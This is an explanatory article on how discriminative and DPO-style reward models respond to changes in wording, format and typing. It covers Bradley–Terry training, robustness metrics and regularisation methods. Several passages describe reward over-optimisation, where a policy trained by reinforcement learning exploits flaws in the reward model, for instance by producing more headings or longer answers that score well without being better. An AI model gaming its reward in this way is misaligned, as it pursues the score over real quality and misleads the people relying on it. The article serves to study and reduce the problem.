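# Discriminative, generative and DPO-style reward models: how robust each is to changes in the input

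## What a reward model does and what robustness means here

A reward model is a language model that scores a response to a prompt, or ranks two responses, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use reward models because training and testing an assistant takes far more judgements than people can supply. The three designs in common use are discriminative, DPO-style and generative. Researchers have found models of each design whose judgements shift after changes in wording, format or typing that should not affect which response is better.

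The score has three main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In evaluation, developers use the score to compare the outputs of finished systems. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats such checks as a complement to learned rewards because they do not capture helpfulness, safety or tone.

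### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen (better) response and a rejected (worse) one. Liu and colleagues cite an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. When someone asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer. The label records the preference but not the reason, which might have been the correct name, the caution or the greater length.

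The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores 1.9 and the rejected one 1.5, the gap is 0.4 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. The probability is 0.50 when the gap is zero and 0.98 when the gap is 4. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

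The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the result. A score of 1.9 therefore has no meaning by itself, and researchers have to recentre scores before comparing them across reward models.

The sign of the gap gives the ranking. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response ranks above the rejected one. The size of the gap gives the confidence, which *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines as the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response is better.

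### The three families

A discriminative reward model adds a linear layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's final hidden state, the vector it computes at the end of the text, into one score. A DPO-style reward model is named after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its score reflects how much more or less probable a response is under the trained model than under a fixed reference model. A generative reward model gives its judgement as text, or as the probability of a verdict token such as "A", "B" or "Yes".

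This three-way split is common but not universal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) uses it, calling the DPO-style family "implicit". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classes DPO-style models as discriminative because both kinds output a number and no text. More importantly, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) points out that a discriminative and a DPO-style model can share their data, loss function and starting language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. Experimenters can therefore isolate the effect of that computation, which is much harder with released models from different laboratories.

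### Robustness as an unchanged ranking

A surface perturbation is a change of wording, format, language or typing that should not change which response is better. A reward model is robust to the perturbation if it ranks the responses in the same order after the change.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the preference pairs of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. It tests the ranking of the responses rather than their scores, because a transformation can justify a lower score even when it preserves the meaning. For example, one prompt reads "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected response, a sentence about common ocean animals, lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is true but names three animals when the user asked for two. One transformation puts ten quotation marks on each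 side of the prompt and of each response. The meaning stays the same, but the responses look worse, and a human marker could fairly lower their scores for style.

Suppose a reward model scores the better response 2.0 and the worse one 1.2, and adding stray quotation marks to both lowers the scores to 1.1 and 0.3. The drop is acceptable, because both responses have the same flaw and the better one still scores higher. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 would be an error, because the added punctuation doesn't change which response is better.

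Changes in scores can do harm even when the ranking stays the same. Wu and colleagues also found transformations that barely affected ranking accuracy but drastically changed the raw scores, which they expect could destabilise reinforcement learning. They therefore describe their accuracy figures as something like a lower bound on the effect of brittleness.

Perturbations also differ in which text they touch. Prompt-side perturbations alter the user's prompt and leave the responses as they were. Zang and colleagues use five:

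- quotation marks and similar formatting for emphasis
- extra spaces around punctuation
- a random username after the instruction
- a random web link after the instruction
- typing errors.

Response-side perturbations change the responses being judged. The same researchers replace words with synonyms, expand the text, reformat it in Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists), translate it, or both translate and restructure it.

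Changes to the prompt are the cleaner test because the two responses stay the same, so a fair judge has no reason to change its preference as long as the request remains legible. Changes to the responses are harder to label "harmless". Expanding an answer adds content that may be good or bad, and automatic rewriting can damage meaning. For example, one transformation in reWordBench deletes a random word, and Wu and colleagues keep the result only if an independent sentence-similarity measure stays at 0.7 or above. They acknowledge that such transformations do not guarantee the same meaning. Some of any measured drop in performance may therefore reflect real changes in the responses' meaning or quality.

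It also matters whether the tester alters one response or both. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) perturbs only the chosen response and measures how often it still wins. This resembles real use, where competing responses differ in format. But unlike in the quotation-mark example, a reversal may be correct if the two responses were close in quality and the change made the chosen one slightly worse.

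### Flips, accuracy drop and loss of confidence

Researchers measure the damage in three ways, which can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 preference pairs correctly. After a perturbation, eight correct rankings become wrong and five wrong ones become correct. The model has flipped 13 rankings, but its ranking accuracy has only gone from 90 to 87 per cent, so the accuracy drop (accuracy on the original pairs minus accuracy on the perturbed ones) is three points.

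Counting flips measures instability but does not separate the eight harmful reversals from the five helpful ones. The drop in accuracy measures net harm but can hide many flips that cancel out. It also depends on the model's original accuracy. A model that ranks at chance has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop may reflect weakness rather than robustness. The original accuracy may also be inflated. Wu and colleagues point out that pure memorisation of the benchmark could, in the extreme, give 100 per cent on the original pairs and zero on the transformed ones.

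Neither measure detects a gap that shrinks without changing sign. If the chosen response leads by 2.0 before the perturbation and by 0.1 after it, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.52. The ranking is still correct, but a small further change could reverse it. Zang and colleagues therefore test confidence, subtracting each pair's confidence after the perturbation from its confidence before. They divide the mean of these differences by their standard deviation to get an effect size, and use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result.

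Confidence depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten keeps all rankings the same but widens the gap of 0.4 to 4 and raises the confidence from 0.60 to 0.98. Comparing raw confidence across families is therefore risky, because their scores may be on different scales. Dividing the average loss by the standard deviation partly solves this problem, but a tiny loss that is nearly identical on every pair then produces a large effect size. Losses on some pairs can also cancel out gains on others, so the average can be near zero even when many rankings flip.

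### Invariance and sensitivity

A model does well on all three measures if its output doesn't change when the input does. A model that returned the same score for every input would be perfectly invariant to surface perturbations, but useless. A reward model also needs sensitivity, the ability to change its ranking when the meaning changes.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of this requirement in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, with a test called Contrast Instructions. Each item pairs two prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the other asks what ROM stands for. The right answers are "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory", and each is wrong for the other prompt. Response consistency is how often the reward model scores the matching response to a prompt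 above the other response. Instruction consistency is how often it scores a response higher with its own prompt than with the lookalike.

The researchers built items from four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase, and chose prompt pairs that an embedding model rated as similar but not equivalent. The discriminative reward models they trained from LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6 per cent on response consistency and 49.4 per cent on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50. The human judges, three of the paper's authors voting on 100 items, scored 82.8 and 81.7 per cent.

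These scores are close to what a model would get if its score hardly depended on the prompt. Such a model would also be stable when the prompt contained typing errors, random usernames or stray links. A good result on prompt-side perturbations is therefore hard to interpret without some evidence that the prompt affects the score. LLaMA-7B is an old, small base model, so these figures are little evidence of how current reward models perform, but the reason for testing both properties still applies.

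Invariance and sensitivity do not have to trade off. One remedy that Shen and colleagues tried was to train for invariance by replacing words in the training responses with synonyms. When they also averaged each response's score with those of similar training examples, response consistency rose to 57.3 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent without the synonym replacement. This gain in sensitivity from training on harmless changes is small, and the model remains far below human level.

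### Why errors cost more in a reward model

Ordinary language models are also brittle. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a single perturbation of the prompts changed the relative ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. When a typing error makes an ordinary classifier fail, the harm is one wrong output, and the failure doesn't make that typing error more common. But a reward model is used inside an optimisation loop, so its errors can affect the inputs it scores next.

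Liu and colleagues explain the mechanism by separating the learned score from the true quality it estimates. The score may be accurate on average over the training comparisons, but optimisation moves the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which include those whose quality the model overestimates. The policy may then produce responses that were rare or absent in the training data, where nobody has checked the score. For example, if the reward model scores responses with Markdown headings too highly, reinforcement learning will make the policy produce more headings. This can happen even when the reward model ranks held-out pairs with high accuracy.

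Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of a human to label comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised a policy against the proxies. As optimisation went on, the score from the large model first rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

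More training data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with current models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, that square root rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Both studies used discriminative proxies and counted errors of every kind, so they show that optimising against a flawed score is dangerous, but not how much of the danger comes from surface features.

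A reward model's error can do harm without ranking a bad response first. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall near a poor output if that output scores above the policy's starting average but below the best output. A test that checks only whether the best response still scores highest would miss this error.

Zang and colleagues come closest to linking surface perturbations themselves to the quality of the final policy. They picked five reward models with low measured risk under perturbation and five with high risk. With each, they trained one policy on clean data and another on data with perturbed prompts and restyled responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style and format. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the perturbed policy tended to do against the clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881.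 The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because choosing models from the two ends of the scale tends to give a stronger correlation than random sampling would.

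## Discriminative reward models: one score from the final hidden state

A discriminative reward model starts as an ordinary language model. The language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, which produces a hidden state for each token, a vector of several thousand numbers. A final layer turns this vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that final layer with a reward head, a linear layer with a single output.

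To score a response, the model joins the prompt and the response into one sequence and processes it in a single pass. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the last token:

$$r = u \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the hidden state, u is the head's list of weights and b is a constant. Because b is the same for every response, it cancels when two scores are compared, so the examples below omit it.

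Discriminative reward models usually compute the score from the last token's hidden state because only that state can reflect the whole response. In most current language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens in both training and use.

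*CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, is a recent example of the design. It adds a randomly initialised head to each of two small Qwen3 models and trains the head and network together. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trains only the head, on 8,000 preference pairs. That head has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so its score is no longer a weighted sum of h.

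### Training on pairs and training on ratings

Most discriminative reward models learn from preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded preference:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected response's score, but never reaches it, so a wider gap always lowers the loss further.

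The strength of each training update depends on 1 − σ(gap). This factor is 0.98 for a pair the model ranks wrongly by 4 points, 0.5 for a tie and 0.02 for a pair it ranks correctly by 4 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this an implicit form of hard-example mining, because pairs the model already separates well soon stop contributing.

The alternative, if annotators gave each response a rating s, is to train by regression, minimising the average of (r − s)². This fixes the scale of the scores. For a response rated 4, a score of 6 is as wrong as a score of 2, whereas under the Bradley–Terry loss no score is too high for a chosen response.

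### Heads with several outputs

Some models predict several ratings and then combine them. The best-known is ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), whose linear head has 19 outputs, one for each attribute. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes two stages of training. The first fits the head by regression on rated responses while the rest of the network stays frozen. A small gating network is then trained on preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to decide how much weight each attribute gets.

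Other designs vary this scheme. *ENCORE* (2025) scores responses against separate safety rules and combines the results with fixed weights. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a pairwise head and a multi-attribute head jointly on one network. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM with 20,000 rated samples, compared with about 585,000 for ArmoRM's regression stage.

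If a reward model combines several linear scores using fixed weights, it is equivalent to a model with a single head, because a weighted sum of linear scores is itself linear. A perturbation therefore works the same way in both. ArmoRM instead uses a gate that sets the weights according to the prompt, so a typing error in the prompt can affect the score by changing both the hidden state and how much each attribute counts.

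### How a change of wording reaches the score

Suppose that the hidden state had only three numbers and that the head's weights were u = (1, −0.5, 2).

| Response | Hidden state h | Score u · h |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.8 − 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.7 |
| Rejected | (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.3 |
| Chosen, paraphrased | (0.8, 0.3, 0.25) | 0.8 − 0.15 + 0.5 = 1.15 |

The chosen response initially scores 0.4 higher than the rejected one. The paraphrase has different tokens, so the network computes a slightly different hidden state. The second number in the hidden state rises by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.05, and the third falls by 0.25, which lowers it by another 0.5. The total drop of 0.55 is larger than the 0.4 lead, so the ranking reverses.

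Only the part of a shift that lies along u changes the score, so a large shift can have no effect. If the paraphrase had moved the hidden state to (1.3, 1.2, 0.5), a shift about four times as long, the score would still be 1.3 − 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.7. The first and second numbers both rise, but their effects on the score cancel.

The ranking also depends on how the perturbation affects the other response's score. If it shifted both hidden states by the same amount, both scores would fall by 0.55 and the gap would stay at 0.4. A perturbation to the prompt can change the scores of two untouched responses because the network reads the prompt along with each response. Both hidden states move, and the ranking stays the same if they move about equally far along u.

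In real models, almost all of the hidden state is irrelevant to the score. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the head's weight vector had a length very close to 1 after training. In their plots for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, hidden states have an average length of roughly 180, while the scores during reinforcement learning lie between about 1 and 3. The component along u is therefore less than 2 per cent of the hidden state's length. A shift of 1 per cent of that length along u would cover most of the range of scores, while a shift of the same size perpendicular to u would leave the score unchanged. Whether a surface change affects the score therefore depends on what training has placed along u.

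The head alone doesn't make it easy to tell which changes of wording will change the score. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, to compare two ways of locating the source of a score in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used discriminative model. One adds up what each part of the network contributes along u. The other swaps one part's activity between the two responses of a pair and measures how far the score moves. On one helpfulness pair, a component of the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the corresponding component of the first layer moved the score by 30 points. The test used a single pair for each category, so the exact numbers mean little. But the pattern fits how a perturbation travels, since a changed token enters at the bottom of the network and every later layer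 recomputes its output from there.

Padding and truncation may also affect the score. Systems often process responses in batches and fill the shorter ones with padding tokens. Hong and colleagues scored responses one at a time during reinforcement learning because padding might distort the scores. *OR Else* cuts each prompt and response to 512 tokens, so an expanded answer could lose its ending, and its score would then come from the middle of a sentence.

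### What the design rules out and what it leaves open

The model scores each response separately, so the order in which a tester presents two responses cannot affect the result. The scores also cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Both problems can occur with a judge that reads two responses together.

The loss protects much less against changes in the text itself. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Pairwise training therefore does not directly stop an added username or web link from moving both scores together. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that scores changed substantially while rankings stayed stable.

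The loss also contains no term that compares a response with its paraphrase, so two wordings of the same answer will score alike only if the network happens to give them similar positions along u. Regression has the same weakness unless the data contains both wordings with the same rating. Wu and colleagues add such a term during training. They found that changing a few words could reverse the preference of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model trained without it, even though the model scored near the top of RewardBench.

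### Features that separated the training pairs

Because preference labels don't record why a response was chosen, training can reward any feature that tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. Each update moves u in the direction of the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. Suppose one number in h tracks length and is 0.3 higher for the longer response. If the chosen response is longer in 70 per cent of pairs, the average chosen-minus-rejected difference in that number is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.12. The head therefore begins to reward length at the start of training, when all the score gaps are near zero and all pairs count equally.

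Giving a longer answer a higher score is not always a mistake, since the longer answer may be more complete. It is a mistake when the longer answer is not better. RM-Bench, built to test this, includes a concise version, a longer plain version and a longer Markdown version of each correct and incorrect answer. In its hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.488 between length and score on these comparisons for a standard Bradley–Terry model. The correlation was 0.123 for a model that builds its score from a small set of non-negative factors. The dependence on length therefore comes partly from the training method and the form of the score, and a linear head can have much less of it.

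Layout can work in the same way. Wu and colleagues found that in all the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, the chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected response puts it under a Markdown heading. When they swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent in one case. The model must have used the format for some of its correct rankings, though the test does not show whether it learned to do this from similar training pairs.

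Nadaf looked for such features inside the Skywork model. For each of six traits, he compared contrasting texts to estimate a direction in the hidden state, then measured how closely that direction aligned with the head (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Verbosity scored 0.32 and formality 0.29, about the same as helpfulness at 0.29. In ArmoRM, no trait scored above 0.08.

These figures are weak evidence of a bias towards wordy or formal answers. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both align positively with the Skywork head, at 0.26 and 0.25. The six directions may therefore share some component of the contrasting texts. When Nadaf tested the traits directly, the Skywork model scored the longer and more heavily formatted versions lower. Those tests used only two or three pairs for each trait, so they are also inconclusive.

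### Dispersed hidden states

Hong and colleagues trace poor generalisation to the Bradley–Terry loss itself. They say "over-optimisation" occurs when a reward model keeps improving on its training data and similar pairs while its performance on new prompts or new kinds of response stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured a different effect, in which a policy exploits an already trained reward model.

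Hong and colleagues start from the gap between two scores, which is the product of the length of u, the distance between the two hidden states, and how well the line between them aligns with u. Training can lower the loss by increasing any of these, but the length of u hardly changes. Updates to u are small early in training because the two hidden states are close together, and small later because the factor 1 − σ(gap), which scales the updates, has shrunk. Training therefore mostly moves the hidden states apart, and it keeps doing so because a wider gap always lowers the loss. Hong and colleagues observed that both this distance and its variation from pair to pair grew during training. They conclude that excessive variation in the length of the hidden states is the main source of over-optimisation.

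Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). It adds a penalty to the loss, equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, multiplied by a small constant λ:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \left( \frac{1}{2|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \left( r_{i,\text{chosen}} + r_{i,\text{rejected}} \right) \right)^2$$

Here |B| is the number of pairs in the batch. In a batch of one pair, scores of 1.7 and 1.3 average 1.5 and incur a penalty of 2.25λ. Scores of 0.2 and −0.2 have the same gap but average 0, so they incur no penalty. The method can push the average toward zero because, as *OR Else* notes, the pairwise loss leaves the zero point of the scale undetermined.

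Hong and colleagues' explanation of why this works does not match the penalty as printed. Differentiating that penalty gives the same pull on every response, in proportion to the batch average. They state instead that the pull on each response is proportional to its own score, which would restrain extreme scores on both sides. Under the printed penalty, scores of 50 and −50 in one pair would cancel and add nothing to the penalty. Since each batch is a random sample, the penalty discourages pair averages that vary widely from prompt to prompt, but it puts no direct limit on the gap within a pair. Even so, the hidden states of models trained with BSR varied less in length and stayed in a similar range on new data.

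### Tests on new prompts and new response models

To test the method, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM in place of human judges. They trained reward models on 51,200 prompts with responses from 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts, on responses from four new language models, and on both together. Each test prompt had four responses. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely a reward model's ranking of these responses matched ArmoRM's, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse order.

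| Base model | New prompts: standard loss | New prompts: with BSR | New prompts and response models: standard loss | New prompts and response models: with BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

BSR helped the two larger models, but it reversed only a small part of the drop in τ. For Qwen2.5 3B under the standard loss, responses from unfamiliar language models lowered τ by 0.118 compared with new prompts alone, and BSR recovered 0.024 of that. ArmoRM is also a discriminative reward model, so better agreement with it may include agreement with its biases.

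Other losses gave mixed support to the theory. One loss pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down separately, which should increase dispersion, and it did worse than the standard loss on every test set. A loss that stops rewarding a wider gap between the two scores past a limit sometimes did slightly better. Dividing the gap by the size of the two scores, which removes the incentive to inflate them, gave the worst results throughout. Hong and colleagues infer that the length of the hidden state carries useful information and should be constrained only mildly. That is plausible, but no experiment changed dispersion while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence does not show that dispersion is the main cause.

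### Whether the results apply to surface perturbations

None of these tests involves rewriting a response and checking whether its ranking changes. The lay summary of *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* mentions "new or slightly different responses", but the main experiments cover only new ones. An answer from an unfamiliar language model differs in content and quality as well as style, so a lower τ does not measure how sensitive a reward model is to wording.

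The closest evidence is a further test on RM-Bench, with reward models based on Llama-3.1 8B. With the strongest penalty, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent on the hard comparisons, where style favours the incorrect answer, and fell from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent on the easy ones, where style favours the correct answer. It fell from 74.0 to 72.5 per cent when both answers had the same style, and overall accuracy stayed at 70 per cent.

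A model that ignored style would do equally well on hard and easy comparisons. The gap in performance between the two shrank from about 41 points to 26, so the model depended less on style, though it did not become better at recognising correct answers. The experiment was not perfectly controlled, because the standard model was the public Skywork checkpoint, which another team had trained.

The effect carried over when Hong and colleagues used each reward model to train a Qwen2.5 1.5B policy by reinforcement learning, with a weaker penalty for the BSR version. The average response length was 2,180 with the standard reward model and 1,337 with BSR. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and corrects for length, the win rate was 8.4 per cent with the standard model and 9.0 per cent with BSR. The policy therefore kept its measured quality with much shorter answers, as one would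 expect if the reward model had stopped rewarding length. The effects of typing errors, stray links and paraphrases remain untested.

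## DPO-style reward models: a score from the change in a response's probability

Unlike a discriminative reward model, a DPO-style reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token, so it can still write responses. Its score is a scaled log-ratio of the response's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

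Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive constant. If β is 0.1, a response whose probability doubled during training scores 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, and one whose probability halved scores about −0.07.

### Where the formula comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the score from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on human preferences. That goal is to find a policy whose responses earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model:

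$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the policy's responses. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. A larger β penalizes moving away from the reference model more heavily.

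To find the best policy, define a new distribution π* by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescaling:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the goal turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

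$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 0.1, and β is 0.1. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) gives 0.8 and 0.544, which sum to Z(x) = 1.344. Dividing by Z(x) gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.595 and 0.405. The log-ratios times β are then −0.03 and 0.07. Neither equals the true reward, but they differ by 0.1, as the rewards do. Adding β log Z(x), which is 0.03, recovers both rewards.

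In a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so both responses in a preference pair have the same Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the two β log Z(x) terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore train π directly on preference pairs:

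$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} \right)$$

This is the same loss that trains a discriminative model, but with a different score. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The strength of the update again depends on 1 − σ(gap).

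Because the score leaves out β log Z(x), a response that scores 0.3 for one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 0.1 for another. A good response can also have a negative score. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected response by 5, both scores are negative, but the chosen response still scores higher. Both probabilities often fall during DPO training, and *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) gives a mathematical explanation.

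Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent that the DPO formula can express, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Some distribution π would therefore give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. If DPO-style models are unusually sensitive to wording, the cause must be the particular π that training finds from a limited set of pairs, rather than the formula itself.

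### One term for each token

A language model computes the probability of a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{k} \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here y_k is the kth token of the response and y_<k is the sequence of tokens before it. In the following example, β is 0.1 and a synonym replaces one word of the chosen response.

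| Response | Log-ratio of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.40 |
| Chosen, with a synonym as token 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 |
| Rejected | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 |

A log-ratio of 1.5 means training made the original word about 4.5 times as probable at that point in the response. A log-ratio of −1.0 means training made the synonym 0.37 times as probable. The swap lowers the chosen response's score by 0.25 points, so the response now ranks below the rejected one, although its meaning is the same.

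The table keeps the third log-ratio at 0.5 for simplicity. In practice it would change too, because both models compute the third token's probability from the tokens before it, including the second. If it rose to 1.6, the score would be 0.26 and the ranking would again be correct, but only narrowly. If it fell to −0.5, the score would be 0.05. A changed word therefore affects the score directly, through its own log-ratio, and indirectly, through the log-ratio of every later token. In a discriminative model, a changed word can affect the score only by changing the final hidden state.

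The constant β sets the scale of the scores, so it affects confidence but not rankings. A measured loss of confidence therefore depends partly on the β that the tester uses.

The sum is exact, but reading each term as a judgement of that token requires a further assumption. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) assumes that the reward for a whole response is a linear combination of rewards for its tokens. Under that assumption, DPO training gives the best estimate of the token rewards, though in practice the quality of the estimate depends on the training data.

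*From $r$ to $Q^*$* includes an encouraging example. The researchers changed a summary to mention a more senior position and a correspondingly higher salary, then computed the log-ratio of every token with a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO-trained model. The false details stood out in the log-ratios, while the other tokens kept similar values in both versions, so the indirect effect on later tokens must have been small here. But this is a single example of a change in meaning, and it does not show that the log-ratios would stay steady after a harmless change.

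Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained language models to turn questions into SQL database queries. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the average DPO score of its own queries kept rising during training, while their accuracy peaked and then fell. The share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0 to 19.6 per cent. In one of these queries, a wrong token that did not appear in the training data had an exceptionally high log-ratio.

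When the researchers added step-by-step reasoning to the training data, the scores levelled off along with accuracy, and the share of broken queries fell from 7.6 to 5.1 per cent. The result shows how much a single token can affect the score. With β = 0.1, a token with a log-ratio of 8 adds 0.8, twice the total for the chosen response in the table. The result concerns a policy that drifted during training, however, so it does not measure how the model would respond to a paraphrase.

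### What the reference model contributes

Without a reference model, the score is the plain log-probability of the response, which falls with length. No token has a probability above one, so each token adds zero or a negative number. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 50-token response scores −50 and a 100-token response scores −100, even if both are equally good. Dividing by the number of tokens would make these two scores equal, but it would not remove the effect of word choice.

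Plain log-probability also favours common wording. Suppose the trained model gives a common word a log-probability of −1 and a rarer synonym −6. Replacing the common word with the synonym then lowers the score by 5, even if preference training never affected either word. Subtracting a reference model's log-probability corrects for this. If the reference model gives the two words log-probabilities of −1.2 and −6.2, both have a log-ratio of 0.2 and the swap does not change the score.

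The reference model therefore acts as a baseline for how predictable the text already was. After this baseline is subtracted, extra length doesn't always raise or always lower the score, because a token's log-ratio can be positive, negative or zero. But a longer response has more terms in the sum, so small log-ratios with the same sign can add up. If training made every token of a wordy style slightly more probable, each extra token would raise a wordy answer's score.

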